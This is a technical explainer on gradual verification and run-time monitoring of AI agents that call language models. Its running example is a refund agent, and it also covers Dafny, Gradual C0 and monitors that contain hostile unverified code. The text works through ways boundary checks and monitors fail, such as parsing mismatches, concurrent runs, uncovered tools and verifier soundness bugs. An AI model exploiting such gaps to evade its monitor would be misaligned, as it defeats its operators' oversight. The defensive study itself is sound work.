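# Gradual verification of AI agents that call learned models: proofs about the known code, run-time checks on what the model returns

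## Specifications, static proofs and run-time checks

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a learned model, usually a large language model, and acting on its outputs. Much of the agent is ordinary code that looks up an order, assembles a prompt, reads the model's reply and sends a payment. Engineers can inspect this known code and, with suitable tools, prove that it does what it should. They mostly cannot prove the same of the learned model, because its behaviour comes from trained parameters. Yet the model's outputs determine what the agent does, often through tool calls, which are requests to run an operation such as a payment or a file read.

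Gradual verification is a technique from programming-language research for programs that a verifier can only partly prove correct. The verifier proves what it can before the program runs, and the running program tests the rest. Researchers developed the technique for imprecise specifications, which state some conditions and mark the rest as unknown. When the technique is applied to agents, the verifier proves the known code correct on the assumption that the model's outputs meet certain conditions. The agent then tests every output against those conditions at the boundary, where values pass between the known code and the model.

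For example, an online shop uses an agent to pay refunds. One order cost 80 euros, and the shop has already refunded 50. A language model reads the customer's latest complaint and proposes the next refund, r. Total refunds on an order must never exceed its price, so r can be at most 30 euros, whatever the complaint says.

### Contracts

A specification is a precise statement of what a program or component must do. The specification of a single component is its contract, which consists of a precondition that the caller must make true before the component starts and a postcondition that must be true of the result. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) joined the two into one formula, now written {P} C {Q} and known as a Hoare triple. It means that if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies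 every such triple.

Hoare observed that once a subroutine is proved to meet its contract, the proof can serve as a lemma for any program that calls the subroutine, and any other subroutine that meets the same contract can take its place. This is much of the reason to use contracts in an agent, since the shop can replace its language model every few months and keep the proof of its payment code, as long as the contract at the boundary stays the same.

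### How a verifier turns a program into a formula

Dafny is a programming language with contracts built into its syntax. In Dafny, the step that adds a refund to the running total looks like this:

```
method Pay(price: int, refunded: int, r: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= refunded <= price
  requires 0 <= r <= price - refunded
  ensures total <= price
{
  total := refunded + r;
}
```

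The `requires` lines are the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, describe what happens next. Dafny translates the method into an intermediate language, Boogie, which computes the weakest precondition wp(C, Q): the least demanding condition on the starting state under which C ends in a state that satisfies Q. For an assignment the calculation is plain substitution. Putting `refunded + r` in place of `total` in the postcondition gives refunded + r ≤ price. What remains to prove is the formula P ⇒ wp(C, Q), in this case

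(0 ≤ refunded ≤ price and 0 ≤ r ≤ price − refunded) ⇒ refunded + r ≤ price.

This formula goes to an automatic solver, typically Z3. As *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) explains for a related tool with the same machinery, the solver receives the negation of the formula and looks for values that satisfy it. If none exist, the proof succeeds. Here, a counterexample would require integers where r is no larger than price − refunded but still pushes the total above the price, and no such integers exist. Without the second `requires` line, there are counterexamples. For example, if the price is 80 and 50 has already been refunded, an r of 40 brings the total to 90.

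An agent that handles complaints all day runs in a loop, and a verifier cannot check a loop of unknown length pass by pass. The programmer must also supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true on entry and that each pass preserves. The Dafny reference manual describes how the verifier proves both parts. If the invariant is refunded ≤ price, the proof shows that it holds after every pass, however many there are. The solver can fail even when the program is correct, and the programmer then adds intermediate assertions or lemmas as hints. Bakšys and colleagues note that the solver gives little diagnostic information and can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The method still scales. Amazon Web Services rewrote and verified its authorization engine in Dafny, and its services call that engine a billion times a second.

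### What a proof covers and what a check covers

A static proof is a machine-checked argument, completed before the program runs, that the program meets its specification on every input. A run-time check tests only the values that actually occur. A proof can also establish that a loop ends, if some bounded quantity shrinks on every pass, whereas observing a loop that is still running cannot show whether it will ever stop. Some conditions cannot be checked at run time because they mention variables that exist only for the proof. Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, give this as one reason against compiling preconditions into checks automatically.

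Another weakness of a run-time check is that it can fail while the program is running, so the program needs a way to handle the failure. A property that has been proved statically needs no such handling, because the proof is finished before the program runs.

What a check does not need is any knowledge of how a value came about, and this makes it useful at the boundary. The chapter *Statements* in Dafny's manual gives a pattern for calling a method that the verifier cannot see into, using a random-number generator as its example. The same pattern fits the refund agent:

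```
method {:extern} AskModel(price: int, refunded: int) returns (r: int)

method NextRefund(price: int, refunded: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures 0 <= r <= price - refunded
{
  r := AskModel(price, refunded);
  expect 0 <= r <= price - refunded;
}
```

The word `extern` marks a method whose body lies outside Dafny, and the declaration of `AskModel` guarantees only the type of its result. The verifier treats the condition after `expect` as true, and the compiler inserts a test that halts the program if it is false. The verifier therefore proves the postcondition of `NextRefund`, which is the precondition of `Pay`, without assuming anything about how the model produced `r`.

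The lower bound in that test is easy to forget. Suppose the check were only r ≤ price − refunded and the model proposed a refund of −20 euros. The recorded total would drop from 50 to 30. If the payment service ignores negative amounts, the customer still has 50 euros, and the agent would accept a further refund of 50, bringing the total paid to 100 euros on an 80-euro order.

Checks are also useful for code that has been proved correct. A Dafny proof applies to the Dafny source code, but the computer runs a translation of that code into another language, such as C#. *A toolkit for automated testing of Dafny* presents a tool that generates tests to check whether the compiled program satisfies the postconditions the verifier has already proved.

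### Why the learned component is the difficulty

The obvious alternative to checking a model is to prove that it meets its contract. For small neural networks this works. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, use the example of a car that must stay within 3 units of the middle of a road. The crosswind shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, and returns a change in velocity c(x, y). Their proof has two parts. A conventional proof shows that any controller whatever keeps the car on the road if

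|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

A specialised solver then shows that the trained network satisfies this inequality. This is the only condition the network has to meet, because the conventional proof covers all the reasoning about wind and roads.

The specialised solvers are limited in what they can verify. Daggitt and colleagues point out that networks are huge and their internal parts have no meaning of their own, so a proof cannot proceed piece by piece as it does for code. The solver in their example accepts only linear conditions.

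*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed in this annual competition. Each problem gives a tool a neural network, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Within a time limit, the tool must either prove that every input satisfying the precondition produces an output satisfying the postcondition, or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

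Those high scores are for fairly simple questions. Many are about whether an image classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel may change slightly; others are about whether an output stays within given bounds, or rises when an input rises. One of the standard networks, for aircraft collision avoidance, has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest in the main track, an image classifier, has 138 million. A benchmark devoted to transformers, the architecture behind language models, uses two models with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because its designers shrank them to make verification possible. The contestants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, so a 94 per cent success rate there does not carry over to networks in general. On a separate set of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within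 the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Language models are hard to verify because they have billions of parameters and because their input is text. Image verification relies on continuity. A small box around a picture contains all its slightly altered versions, and a solver can reason about the box as a whole. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that text has no comparably tractable neighbourhoods. Checking every input separately is not feasible either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may need as many queries as there are inputs, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, there are 10^100 inputs of twenty tokens.

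A weaker result is possible for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply passes a given test. The program explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most likely branches, and adds up the probability of the complete replies that pass and of those that fail. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the probability of the replies it has not yet explored. The program was run on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, with replies capped at 32 tokens or fewer, and took about two minutes per prompt. On a test for insecure program code, the bounds left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. A verdict of "safe" meant that the reply had at least a 90 per cent chance of passing, so a refund agent with that verdict might still overpay one time in ten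 on the certified prompt.

Even a much faster prover would need a formal statement of the property to prove. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that a property such as harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to whichever test is used in its place. Similarly, nobody can write down a formula for the refund that a given customer of the shop deserves. But the payment code only needs the refund r to satisfy 0 ≤ r ≤ 30, and a computer can check that instantly, whether r came from a small network or the largest language model.

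### The argument in five premises

The safety argument for the refund agent keeps the conventional half of the car proof, which covers any controller that meets the condition, but replaces the proof about the network with a check on each output. In general, the safety argument for such a system has five premises.

1. The known code meets the system's specification if every model call meets its contract.
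2. The check accepts only outputs that meet the contract.
3. What happens after a rejection also keeps the specification.
4. Every effect of the model passes through the boundary.
5. The specification and the assumptions about tools and world are right.

Therefore the system is safe whatever the model does.

By premise 4, the model can affect the world only through outputs that the monitor, the program that carries out the checks, has examined. If the monitor accepts an output, premises 2 and 1 imply that the agent meets the specification; if it rejects the output, premise 3 implies this. By premise 5, an agent that meets the specification is safe. Since no step depends on the model's training or intentions, the conclusion would hold even if an attacker had written the customer's complaint and controlled every word of the model's reply. However, a safe agent may not be useful. If the model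 proposed 500 euros every time, the shop's agent would be safe but would never pay anyone.

Verifiers routinely prove statements like premise 1, and Dafny can prove it for the refund code. Premise 2 can fail even when the check only compares integers, because the model returns text and some code has to convert that text to a number. If the monitor parses "30,00" as thirty and the payment service parses it as three thousand, the monitor has approved a different payment from the one the service makes.

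Premise 3 depends on the setting. The `expect` statement halts the program, which is harmless for a refund but could be fatal for a car in a crosswind. Many systems therefore use a fallback, a simpler component that takes control when a check fails. Premise 4 is called complete mediation. It fails if, for example, the refund agent also has a tool for issuing vouchers that no check covers, or a web browser logged in to the shop's bank.

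Premise 5 covers everything else that has to be right. According to the official Dafny guide, a proof shows that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" The refund rule, for example, would allow 30 euros to a customer who never returned the goods. The figure of 50 euros already refunded also has to be accurate and stay so until the payment goes through. If two copies of the agent handle the same order at once, each can read 50, approve 30 and pay. Both checks pass, but the shop has refunded 110 euros on an 80-euro order. The tools have to be right too. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) recounts that earlier work found soundness bugs, which can let a wrong program pass as correct, in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. In the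 refund agent, it includes the verifier, the compiler, the shop's ledger and the payment service, but not the language model.

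## Partial specifications in gradual verification

In the Dafny version of the refund agent, the programmer wrote the run-time check on the model's output by hand, in the `expect` line. Without that line, Dafny rejects the program because nothing else establishes the precondition of `Pay`. A gradual verifier accepts the program without the line if the programmer has marked the model's contract as incomplete. The verifier works out which condition is missing and inserts the check itself.

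### From unknown types to unknown conditions

The idea comes from gradual typing, which Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced in 2006 for programs that declare the types of some variables and leave others unknown. *Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) summarizes how it works. Suppose a program passes a value of unknown type to a function that expects an integer. The type checker accepts the call, since the value may be an integer, and inserts a test that stops the program if it isn't. Where the declared types already guarantee that a value has the expected type, the checker inserts no test, so a fully typed program runs without extra tests.

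In 2018 Johannes Bader, Jonathan Aldrich and Éric Tanter applied the same idea to contracts and designed the first gradual verifier. They wanted to reduce the work of verification. According to *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (Zimmerman, DiVincenzo and Aldrich, 2023), proving a program correct often takes ten times the human effort of writing it, and most of that effort goes into loop invariants, lemmas and other hints that serve only the proof. The 2018 design lets the programmer write a question mark for whatever is missing. The formula `? && r >= 0` means that r is at least 0 and that more may be true. A `?` alone guarantees nothing. A formula is called imprecise if it contains a question mark and precise otherwise.

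Their system could not handle lists, trees and other structures that grow while the program runs. In 2020, Jenna Wise, who now publishes as Jenna DiVincenzo, and several colleagues extended the approach to these structures, but they did not implement it. Their design also checked every condition at run time, including those the verifier had already proved. Gradual C0 was the first gradual verifier for such structures that programmers could use, and it omits the run-time checks that a proof has made unnecessary.

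### What the question mark allows

An imprecise formula `? && P` stands for any condition that implies P and does not contradict itself. In an example from Zimmerman and colleagues, `? && x > 0` can stand for x = 2 but not x = 0. When a proof needs a condition that does not follow from P, the verifier may assume it if it is consistent with everything established so far, but must insert a run-time check wherever it does so.

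A definition in *Gradual Exact Logic* (Zimmerman and DiVincenzo, 2024) makes the rule exact. The imprecise triple {? ∧ P} C {Q} is valid if there is some satisfiable condition P′ such that P′ implies P and {P′} C {Q} is a valid Hoare triple. For example,

{? ∧ true} x := x + 1 {x > 0}

is valid, because x ≥ 0 can serve as P′.

The definition requires satisfiability because otherwise the verifier could assume "false" and accept any program. A Hoare triple whose precondition is false is valid for every program and every postcondition, since no starting state could refute it. The run-time check inserted for that assumption would then fail on every run.

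In the refund program the price is 80 euros and the shop has already refunded 50. The relevant triple is

{? ∧ r ≥ 0} total := 50 + r {total ≤ 80}.

The triple is valid, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 30 as P′. If the contract specified r ≥ 40 instead, P′ would have to imply both r ≥ 40 and r ≤ 30. No number satisfies both, so the triple would be invalid and the verifier would report an error before the program runs.

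Many other conditions could serve as P′ in the valid case. For example, r = 20 would complete the proof, but a check for it would stop the program on a legitimate refund of 10 euros. Gradual C0 therefore looks for the weakest assumption that completes the proof, or an approximation to it. Here the weakest assumption is r ≤ 30.

Zimmerman and DiVincenzo also show that the static half of the method establishes little about an imprecise contract. By their definition, a triple with such a contract is valid if and only if at least one starting state satisfies P and leads to a final state that satisfies Q. A single good value such as r = 20 is therefore enough to make the refund triple valid, and only the inserted check protects against bad values. They prove that incorrectness logic, which finds bugs by showing that a program can reach a bad state, uses the same kind of statement. Their proofs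 cover a very small language without loops, method calls or heap memory, and their definition does not cover the run-time checks.

### The refund program with an imprecise contract

Gradual C0 works on programs in C0, a safe subset of C for teaching. In its notation the refund agent looks like this, with the body of `askModel` left out:

```
int askModel(int price, int refunded)
  //@ requires 0 <= refunded && refunded <= price;
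  //@ ensures ? && \result >= 0;

int pay(int price, int refunded, int r)
  /*@ requires 0 <= refunded && refunded <= price &&
               0 <= r && r <= price - refunded; @*/
  //@ ensures \result <= price;
{ return refunded + r; }

int handleComplaint(int price, int refunded)
  //@ requires 0 <= refunded && refunded <= price;
  //@ ensures \result <= price;
{
  int r = askModel(price, refunded);
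  return pay(price, refunded, r);
}
```

The tool verifies each function separately by symbolic execution. It goes through the body statement by statement, using symbols in place of numbers, and keeps a path condition, the set of facts it has established about those symbols. In `handleComplaint`, it starts with p for the price and d for the amount already refunded, and the precondition gives the first fact, 0 ≤ d ≤ p.

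At the call to `askModel`, the verifier must show that 0 ≤ d ≤ p, which is already in the path condition. It then introduces a new symbol v for the result and adds the contract's guarantee, v ≥ 0, to the path condition. Because the contract contains a question mark, the verifier also marks the current state as imprecise.

The call to `pay` requires 0 ≤ d ≤ p, 0 ≤ v and v ≤ p − d. Everything except the last condition is in the path condition. The last does not follow from it, since v could be larger than p, but it does not contradict it either, since v could be 0. In an imprecise state that is good enough. The verifier adds v ≤ p − d to the path condition, translates it back into the program's own variables and inserts one line before the payment:

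```
assert(r <= price - refunded);
```

The contract of `pay` then guarantees that the new total is at most p. This is the postcondition of `handleComplaint`, so this last step needs no run-time check.

For the 80-euro order, the inserted line compares r with 30. If the model outputs 20 euros, the check passes and the total rises to 70. If it outputs 40, the program stops before it pays anything. Gradual C0 provides no fallback for a failed check.

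Small changes to the model's contract change what happens at the call to `pay`:

| Postcondition of `askModel` | Outcome at the call to `pay` |
|---|---|
| `0 <= \result && \result <= price - refunded` | Proof succeeds, no check |
| `? && \result >= 0` | Check that r ≤ price − refunded |
| `?` | Check of both bounds on r |
| `\result >= 0` | Error, because a precise contract leaves no room for assumptions |
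| `? && \result > price` | Error, because the required condition contradicts the contract |

The check also changes when the contracts change. If the shop adds a limit of 25 euros per refund to the precondition of `pay`, the verifier inserts the extra test the next time it runs.

The drawback of this leniency is that the verifier also treats the programmer's own mistakes after the model call as gaps, because a state that has become imprecise stays imprecise. Suppose the programmer types `2 * r` instead of `r` in the call to `pay`. The verifier would report an error under the complete contract in the first row of the table, but under the imprecise contract it inserts a check that 2r ≤ price − refunded and accepts the program. The shop still never refunds more than the price, but some customers receive twice the proposed sum, and for others the agent stops. The function `pay` avoids this problem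 because its contract is precise and it makes no model call, so the verifier must prove it outright. It therefore helps to keep as much of the agent as possible in functions like this.

### Branches and memory

The rules for branches are lenient in the same way. Suppose that after the model call the agent has a branch for angry customers that calls `pay` with price + 1 euros, which can never satisfy the precondition. An ordinary verifier would report the error. In an imprecise state, Gradual C0 accepts the program as long as the other branch verifies, and inserts a check that stops any run about to enter the bad branch. If only one of two branches needs a check, the generated program stores the test's outcome in a Boolean variable and runs the check only if it took that branch.

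Memory is harder to reason about because two variables can refer to the same location. DiVincenzo and colleagues illustrate this with a function that subtracts the balance of one bank account from that of another and stores the difference in the first. Its precondition guarantees that the first balance is at least as large as the second and that the second is not negative, so the verifier can prove that the difference is not negative. But it cannot determine whether the two variables refer to the same account, in which case writing to the first balance would also change the second. The verifier therefore discards what it had established about the second balance and inserts a run-time check that this balance is still at least 0. If the contract stated that the accounts are distinct, the verifier would not need this check.

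Gradual C0 uses permissions to reason about such cases. The formula `acc(a->balance)` means that the current function may read and write that field. A contract that mentions a field must also include the permission for it, unless the contract contains a question mark, which can stand for the missing permission. A special form of "and" requires that the permissions on its two sides refer to different memory locations.

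When the verifier cannot prove that a function has a permission, the program has to check for it at run time. Gradual C0 gives every object an identifying number and keeps a hash table of the fields that the current function owns. Creating an object adds its fields to the table, and the program checks a permission by looking it up there. To test that the nodes of a list are all distinct, the program adds them one by one to a temporary table and stops if a node is already there.

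At a function call, the contract determines which permissions the caller passes to the function. A function with a precise precondition receives permissions only for the fields that the precondition names. If the precondition is imprecise, the function receives all of its caller's permissions, because the question mark might stand for any of them. The verifier must then assume that the function may have changed any of that memory, so it discards every fact about the heap and relies on run-time checks after the call.

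How an agent passes data to a model therefore affects what the verifier can rely on after the call. The listing above passes two integers, which are copies, so the facts about the price and the earlier refunds survive the call. If it instead passed a pointer to the order record, under an imprecise precondition, the verifier could no longer rely on either figure. Worse, a check that reads the price from the record would use whatever price the called function had left there.

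### Effort saved and running time

An example from DiVincenzo and colleagues shows the saving in effort. A function adds a node to the end of a linked list, and the programmer wants to prove that a list without cycles still has none afterwards. The program and the specification that the programmer cares about take 18 lines. A conventional proof in Viper, the static verifier on which Gradual C0 builds, takes another 27. These include a loop invariant that divides the list into three parts, a lemma that joins two cycle-free stretches into one, and instructions for when to open and close the recursive definition of "cycle-free".

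With Gradual C0, the programmer can write only the precondition and postcondition and put `?` as the loop invariant. The verifier still proves that the returned list is not empty and that the writes to the new node are safe. The program checks the rest at run time by traversing the whole list, so the checks take longer as the list grows. If this is too slow, the programmer can add invariants for memory safety and leave only the absence of cycles to a run-time check.

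The refund agent's loop likewise needed an invariant, refunded ≤ price. If the programmer writes `?` instead, the verifier inserts that condition as a check on each pass through the loop.

Run-time checks can also reveal a wrong specification sooner than a proof attempt does. DiVincenzo and colleagues swapped the two cases in the definition of "cycle-free". In Viper the mistake became apparent only after three rounds of added annotations, while Gradual C0 exposed it in the first round, on a test list with one node. They had also fully proved a helper function that rotates part of an AVL tree (a self-balancing search tree), but its contract was too narrow for the function that called it. A failed run-time check revealed this before they began proving the 50-line caller.

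To measure running time, they wrote complete specifications for four data structures: a sorted list, a binary search tree, an AVL tree and a tree in which each node records the size of its subtree. They then replaced conditions with question marks. There are more than 2^100 ways to do this, so they sampled 16 random routes from an empty specification to the full one, which gave 10,852 partial specifications in all. For comparison, they built a version that checks everything at run time, as the 2020 design would.

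Averaged over all samples of a given structure and workload, Gradual C0 took between 11.5 and 34.4 per cent less time than the version that checks everything. In the worst samples it took between 2.4 and 7 times as long, mostly where less than a fifth of the specification was in place and the bookkeeping for branches outweighed the savings. Adding conditions to a specification adds checks at first, and the run time falls substantially only once enough conditions are in place for the proofs to succeed. A completely specified program has no checks left and runs at full speed. The comparison favours Gradual C0, because the version that checks everything was not optimised at all.

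Most of the largest slowdowns came from recursive conditions in contracts, such as "this list is sorted", which the program must test node by node. The refund agent has no such conditions. Its one check compares two integers, which takes negligible time compared with a call to a language model.

### The gradual guarantee

The gradual guarantee is the requirement that leaving out part of a correct specification should not cause new error messages. DiVincenzo and colleagues state it for two versions of a program that are identical except that the second has less precise specifications. If the first version verifies, so does the second, and the second runs at least as far as the first.

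Gradual C0 accepted every sampled partial specification, each of which came from a correct complete one. This is good evidence for the first half of the guarantee, but not a proof. Zimmerman and colleagues expected a proof to be straightforward in their formal system but left it for later work.

The guarantee protects programmers from spurious errors, but a verifier that accepted every program and never inserted a check would satisfy it, so it does not stop the shop from overpaying.

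### The soundness theorem and the bug it exposed

The shop's protection depends on soundness. Zimmerman and colleagues start with a strict way of running a program, in which the computer checks every contract, loop invariant and memory access, and stops at the first violation. They then prove that the much smaller set of checks the verifier inserts is sufficient.

The proof has two parts, progress and preservation. Progress shows that if the verifier's analysis covers the program's current state and the inserted checks for the next statement pass, the strict execution can carry out that statement without getting stuck. Preservation shows that the analysis also covers the resulting state. Since the analysis covers the starting state, the argument applies at every step, and the program can get stuck only at an inserted check that fails. For the refund agent, this means that the total cannot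 exceed the price as long as the `assert` line passes and each function keeps its contract.

This adds one possibility to premise 1, so the known code either meets its specification or stops. The theorem relies on the solver that decides whether one formula follows from another, so the solver is part of the trusted base. The theorem does not cover concurrent programs, so it guarantees nothing when two copies of the agent handle the same order at once.

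While working on the proof, Zimmerman and colleagues discovered that Gradual C0 was unsound. The bug involved conditions that the programmer has named, whose definitions the verifier doesn't use until the program explicitly opens them. In their example, a function first establishes a named condition whose entire definition is `?`. It then creates a memory cell, stores 0 in it, and calls a second function, which requires the named condition and writes 1 into the cell. The first function then returns the contents of the cell, and its contract guarantees that the result is 0.

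The box was closed before the cell existed, so in the static analysis the second function had no permission to change the cell. The verifier therefore proved that the result would be 0 and inserted no check on it. At run time, however, the program checked the contents of the box, found a question mark and passed on every permission it had, including the one for the new cell. The function returned 1, violating a contract that the tool had reported as proved.

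Tests on thousands of partial specifications had not revealed this bug. The 2020 design would have caught the violation, because it checked the postcondition at run time regardless of any proof. The bug arose because Gradual C0 omits checks that a proof seems to make redundant, and the question mark covered different things in the static and run-time halves of the tool.

Zimmerman and colleagues favoured fixing this at run time with a list of permissions that a given call may not hand over. The second function would then have failed its permission check when it tried to write to the cell. Gradual C0 adopted a simpler solution that they had also described. If a precondition contains a question mark anywhere inside its named conditions, the verifier discards its facts about memory at the call. In the example, the result then needs a run-time check, which fails.

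### Functions inside contracts

Contracts in Gradual C0 could at first refer to variables, fields and named conditions, but not call functions. This ruled out many natural specifications. For example, the obvious way to express the rule that total refunds on an order must not exceed its price is with a function that adds up a list of payments.

Mutlu (2025) designed such an extension in *Expanding Specification Capabilities of a Gradual Verifier with Pure Functions*. A pure function has no side effects, so a contract can call it without changing the program's state. In Mutlu's example, a loop computes factorials, and its contract specifies that the result equals that of a short recursive definition.

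If the precondition of a pure function contains a question mark, the function may read fields for which it has no stated permission. In Mutlu's design, the verifier adds the missing permission to the precondition and requires it at every call. This does not work for recursive named conditions that contain a question mark, because what the condition includes could differ between the caller and the function. The design rejects functions with such preconditions.

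*Gradually Verifying Unfolding Expressions & Pure Functions* (Torek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the soundness proof that Mutlu left to others, by extending the theorem of Zimmerman and colleagues. Symbolic execution of a recursive function would never end, because without actual values a verifier has to follow both the case that stops and the case that calls the function again. The paper's verifier therefore evaluates the body once and uses only the postcondition for the inner call. This is sound, but the verifier will fail to prove some true statements.

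### What the method expects of unverified code

Gradual verification is meant for code that programmers have not verified yet. DiVincenzo and colleagues note that in Gradual C0 the verifier must have access even to the unverified code. A language model does not meet this condition, and this affects the refund program.

The contract of `askModel` specifies that the result is at least 0, so the verifier left the lower bound out of the inserted check. This is justified for ordinary code, because the verifier also examines the function's body and either proves the bound there or inserts a check at the end. It can do neither for a language model, whose parameters contain no statements it could analyze and no last line before which it could insert a check. If the model returns −20 euros, the `assert` line compares −20 with 30 and passes, leaving the shop open to the same overpayment as before.

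The programmer can close this gap by using `?` alone as the postcondition, which guarantees nothing about the model's output. The verifier then inserts checks for both bounds in the calling function, whose code it has. Alternatively, the programmer can wrap the model call in a small function of ordinary code and let the verifier insert the check for the lower bound at the end of that function. In either case, a contract for a model may state only what known code has tested.

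The wrapper also has to turn the model's reply into a number. Gradual C0 cannot verify that step because it does not support strings or arrays, so the proof would not cover a mistake in reading "30,00".

A language model also can't be annotated step by step until it is fully verified. The programmer of the list function could begin with a question mark and replace it with invariants over time until every check had disappeared, but the check on r has to run on every refund for as long as the agent is in use. The gradual guarantee helps little here, because it starts from a fully specified version that verifies, and the model has no such version. DiVincenzo and colleagues suggest that future gradual verifiers should borrow from earlier work on C programs, which protects verified code with checks where it meets unverified code and needs no access to the unverified code.

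## Calls from verified code into code that cannot be inspected

Suppose the shop replaces its language model with a complaint-handling component from an outside supplier. The component is ordinary software, but the supplier keeps the source code secret, so the shop's verifier can't examine it any better than it could examine the model. Gradual C0 doesn't help because it needs access to the unverified code. The shop can still check the values that pass between its own code and the component, and it can restrict what the component can do between those checks.

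### Higher-order contracts and blame

Checks are simple when only plain values cross the boundary between caller and function. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function f that takes an integer greater than 9 and returns one between 0 and 99. One check tests the argument when it enters f, and the caller is at fault if that check fails. Another tests the result when it leaves, and f is at fault if that one fails. Assigning a failed check to one side of the boundary is called blame.

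It gets harder when a function crosses. Suppose the agent lets the component pay refunds itself, by passing it a function `refund`. For the order that cost 80 euros, of which the shop has already refunded 50, the contract of the component's main function, `settle`, could be

settle : ([0, 30] → [50, 80]) → [0, 30].

The part in parentheses describes `refund`, which takes an amount of at most 30 euros and returns the new total. The last range describes the result of `settle`, which is the amount it has refunded.

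No check on entry can establish that `refund` meets its part of the contract, because that would mean trying it on every argument. Watching the calls inside `settle` is not enough either, since the component may store `refund` and call it later from somewhere else. Findler and Felleisen's solution is to wait. The contract system wraps the function in a new one that carries out the checks whenever anyone calls it. In simplified form, the rule is:

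```
wrap(test, x, p, n)  = x if test(x) is true, otherwise blame p
wrap(A -> B, f, p, n) = the function that takes y and returns
                        wrap(B, f(wrap(A, y, n, p)), p, n)
```

Here p is the party responsible for values the wrapped function returns, and n is the party responsible for values passed to it. The two swap places for the argument y, because the caller supplies it.

For `settle`, p is the component and n is the agent. When the agent passes `refund` as the argument, the roles swap, so the agent is responsible for what `refund` returns. If the component then calls `refund` with 40 euros, the roles swap again for the number 40, so the test fails and the component is blamed. Findler and Felleisen also give a shortcut, which is to count the arrows that have the condition somewhere on their left. The function is responsible if the count is even, and the caller is responsible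 if it is odd.

A contract violation may be detected long after the call that set up the contract. In DrScheme, a programming environment that Findler and Felleisen worked on, plug-ins could register a function that builds a panel for the preferences window. The contract on this function applies from registration, but it can fail only when a user opens the window. Such a contract can also compare the state before and after a call. The one for preference panels saves the list of existing panels, runs the plug-in's function, and then checks that the old panels all remain, in the same order, behind the new one.

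The contract for `settle` tests each refund amount without counting earlier refunds. If the component calls `refund` twice with 30 euros, both amounts pass, and the second payment brings the total to 110 euros. The check on the result of `refund` fails, but only after the money has been paid. It correctly blames the agent, which supplied a function that was supposed to keep the total within 80 euros for any amount up to 30. The agent should have required that the amount plus all earlier refunds stay within the price. That condition depends on past calls, so the contract needs a record of them. *Temporal Higher-Order Contracts*, by Disney, Flanagan and McCarthy, extends contracts to properties of this kind.

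### A verified web server with an unverified request handler

*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) combines contracts of this sort with a monitor on input and output. Its system, SCIO\*, is for programs written in F\*, which, like Dafny, passes proof obligations to an automatic solver. The main example is a small web server with a proof that it responds to every request. To produce the responses, the server calls an unverified and possibly hostile request handler, which receives the client's connection, the request and a function `send` for returning the response.

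The server's proof depends on several conditions at this boundary, and SCIO\* enforces them in different ways:

| Condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|
| The handler receives a valid request that has had no response yet | None, since the proof about the server covers it |
| The handler calls `send` only with a valid response, and only if the request has had none yet | Contract check when the handler calls `send` |
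| The handler has responded to the client or returns an error | Contract check when the handler returns |
| The handler opens files in one folder only, reads and closes only those, and writes nothing itself | Monitor's check before each operation |

The last condition needs a monitor because a check on return would come too late. If the handler had opened the password file, it could have sent the contents over the network before it returned.

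The monitor enforces the policy through a library of input and output operations. Each operation first checks whether the policy allows it and, if not, returns an error and does nothing else. The handler cannot bypass the library, because it must be written as a function that receives its operations as a parameter, and its type must fit every possible library and policy, including a policy that forbids everything. This type is the handler's weak interface, and it contains no conditions to prove. Adding the monitor produces an intermediate interface, which guarantees only that the handler follows the policy. The contract checks supply the remaining conditions of the strong interface, which the server's proof relies on.

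These checks read the monitor's record. A full trace would grow without limit, so the programmer chooses a smaller summary and proves that it agrees with the trace. For the web server, the summary consists of the files the handler has opened, whether the current request has had a response, and the connections that have been written to. The check on return tests that the client's connection was added to the list of connections during the call. The trace also distinguishes the server's operations from the handler's, so the policy can forbid the handler from writing while allowing the server to write on its behalf through `send`.

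Andrici and colleagues tried five hostile handlers. One reported success without responding, and another tried to send the word "hello", which is not a valid web response. The other three tried, respectively, to open the password file, write directly to the client, and open a new network connection. The checks stopped all five. When a check fails, it produces an error value and the server sends the client an error message, which also counts as a response. In Dafny or Gradual C0, a failed check would halt the server.

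F\* requires the programmer to prove two facts about the check on return. Premise 2 is that if the check passes and the handler has followed the policy, the condition holds. Premise 3 is that if the check fails, the error value that replaces the result also satisfies the condition. The server's condition allows this because it accepts either a response or an error.

The soundness theorem covers every handler. Let P be a program with a proof that it has property ψ, P↓ the compiled program with its checks, and C any unverified code with the weak interface. Then

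beh(C[P↓]) ⊆ ψ,

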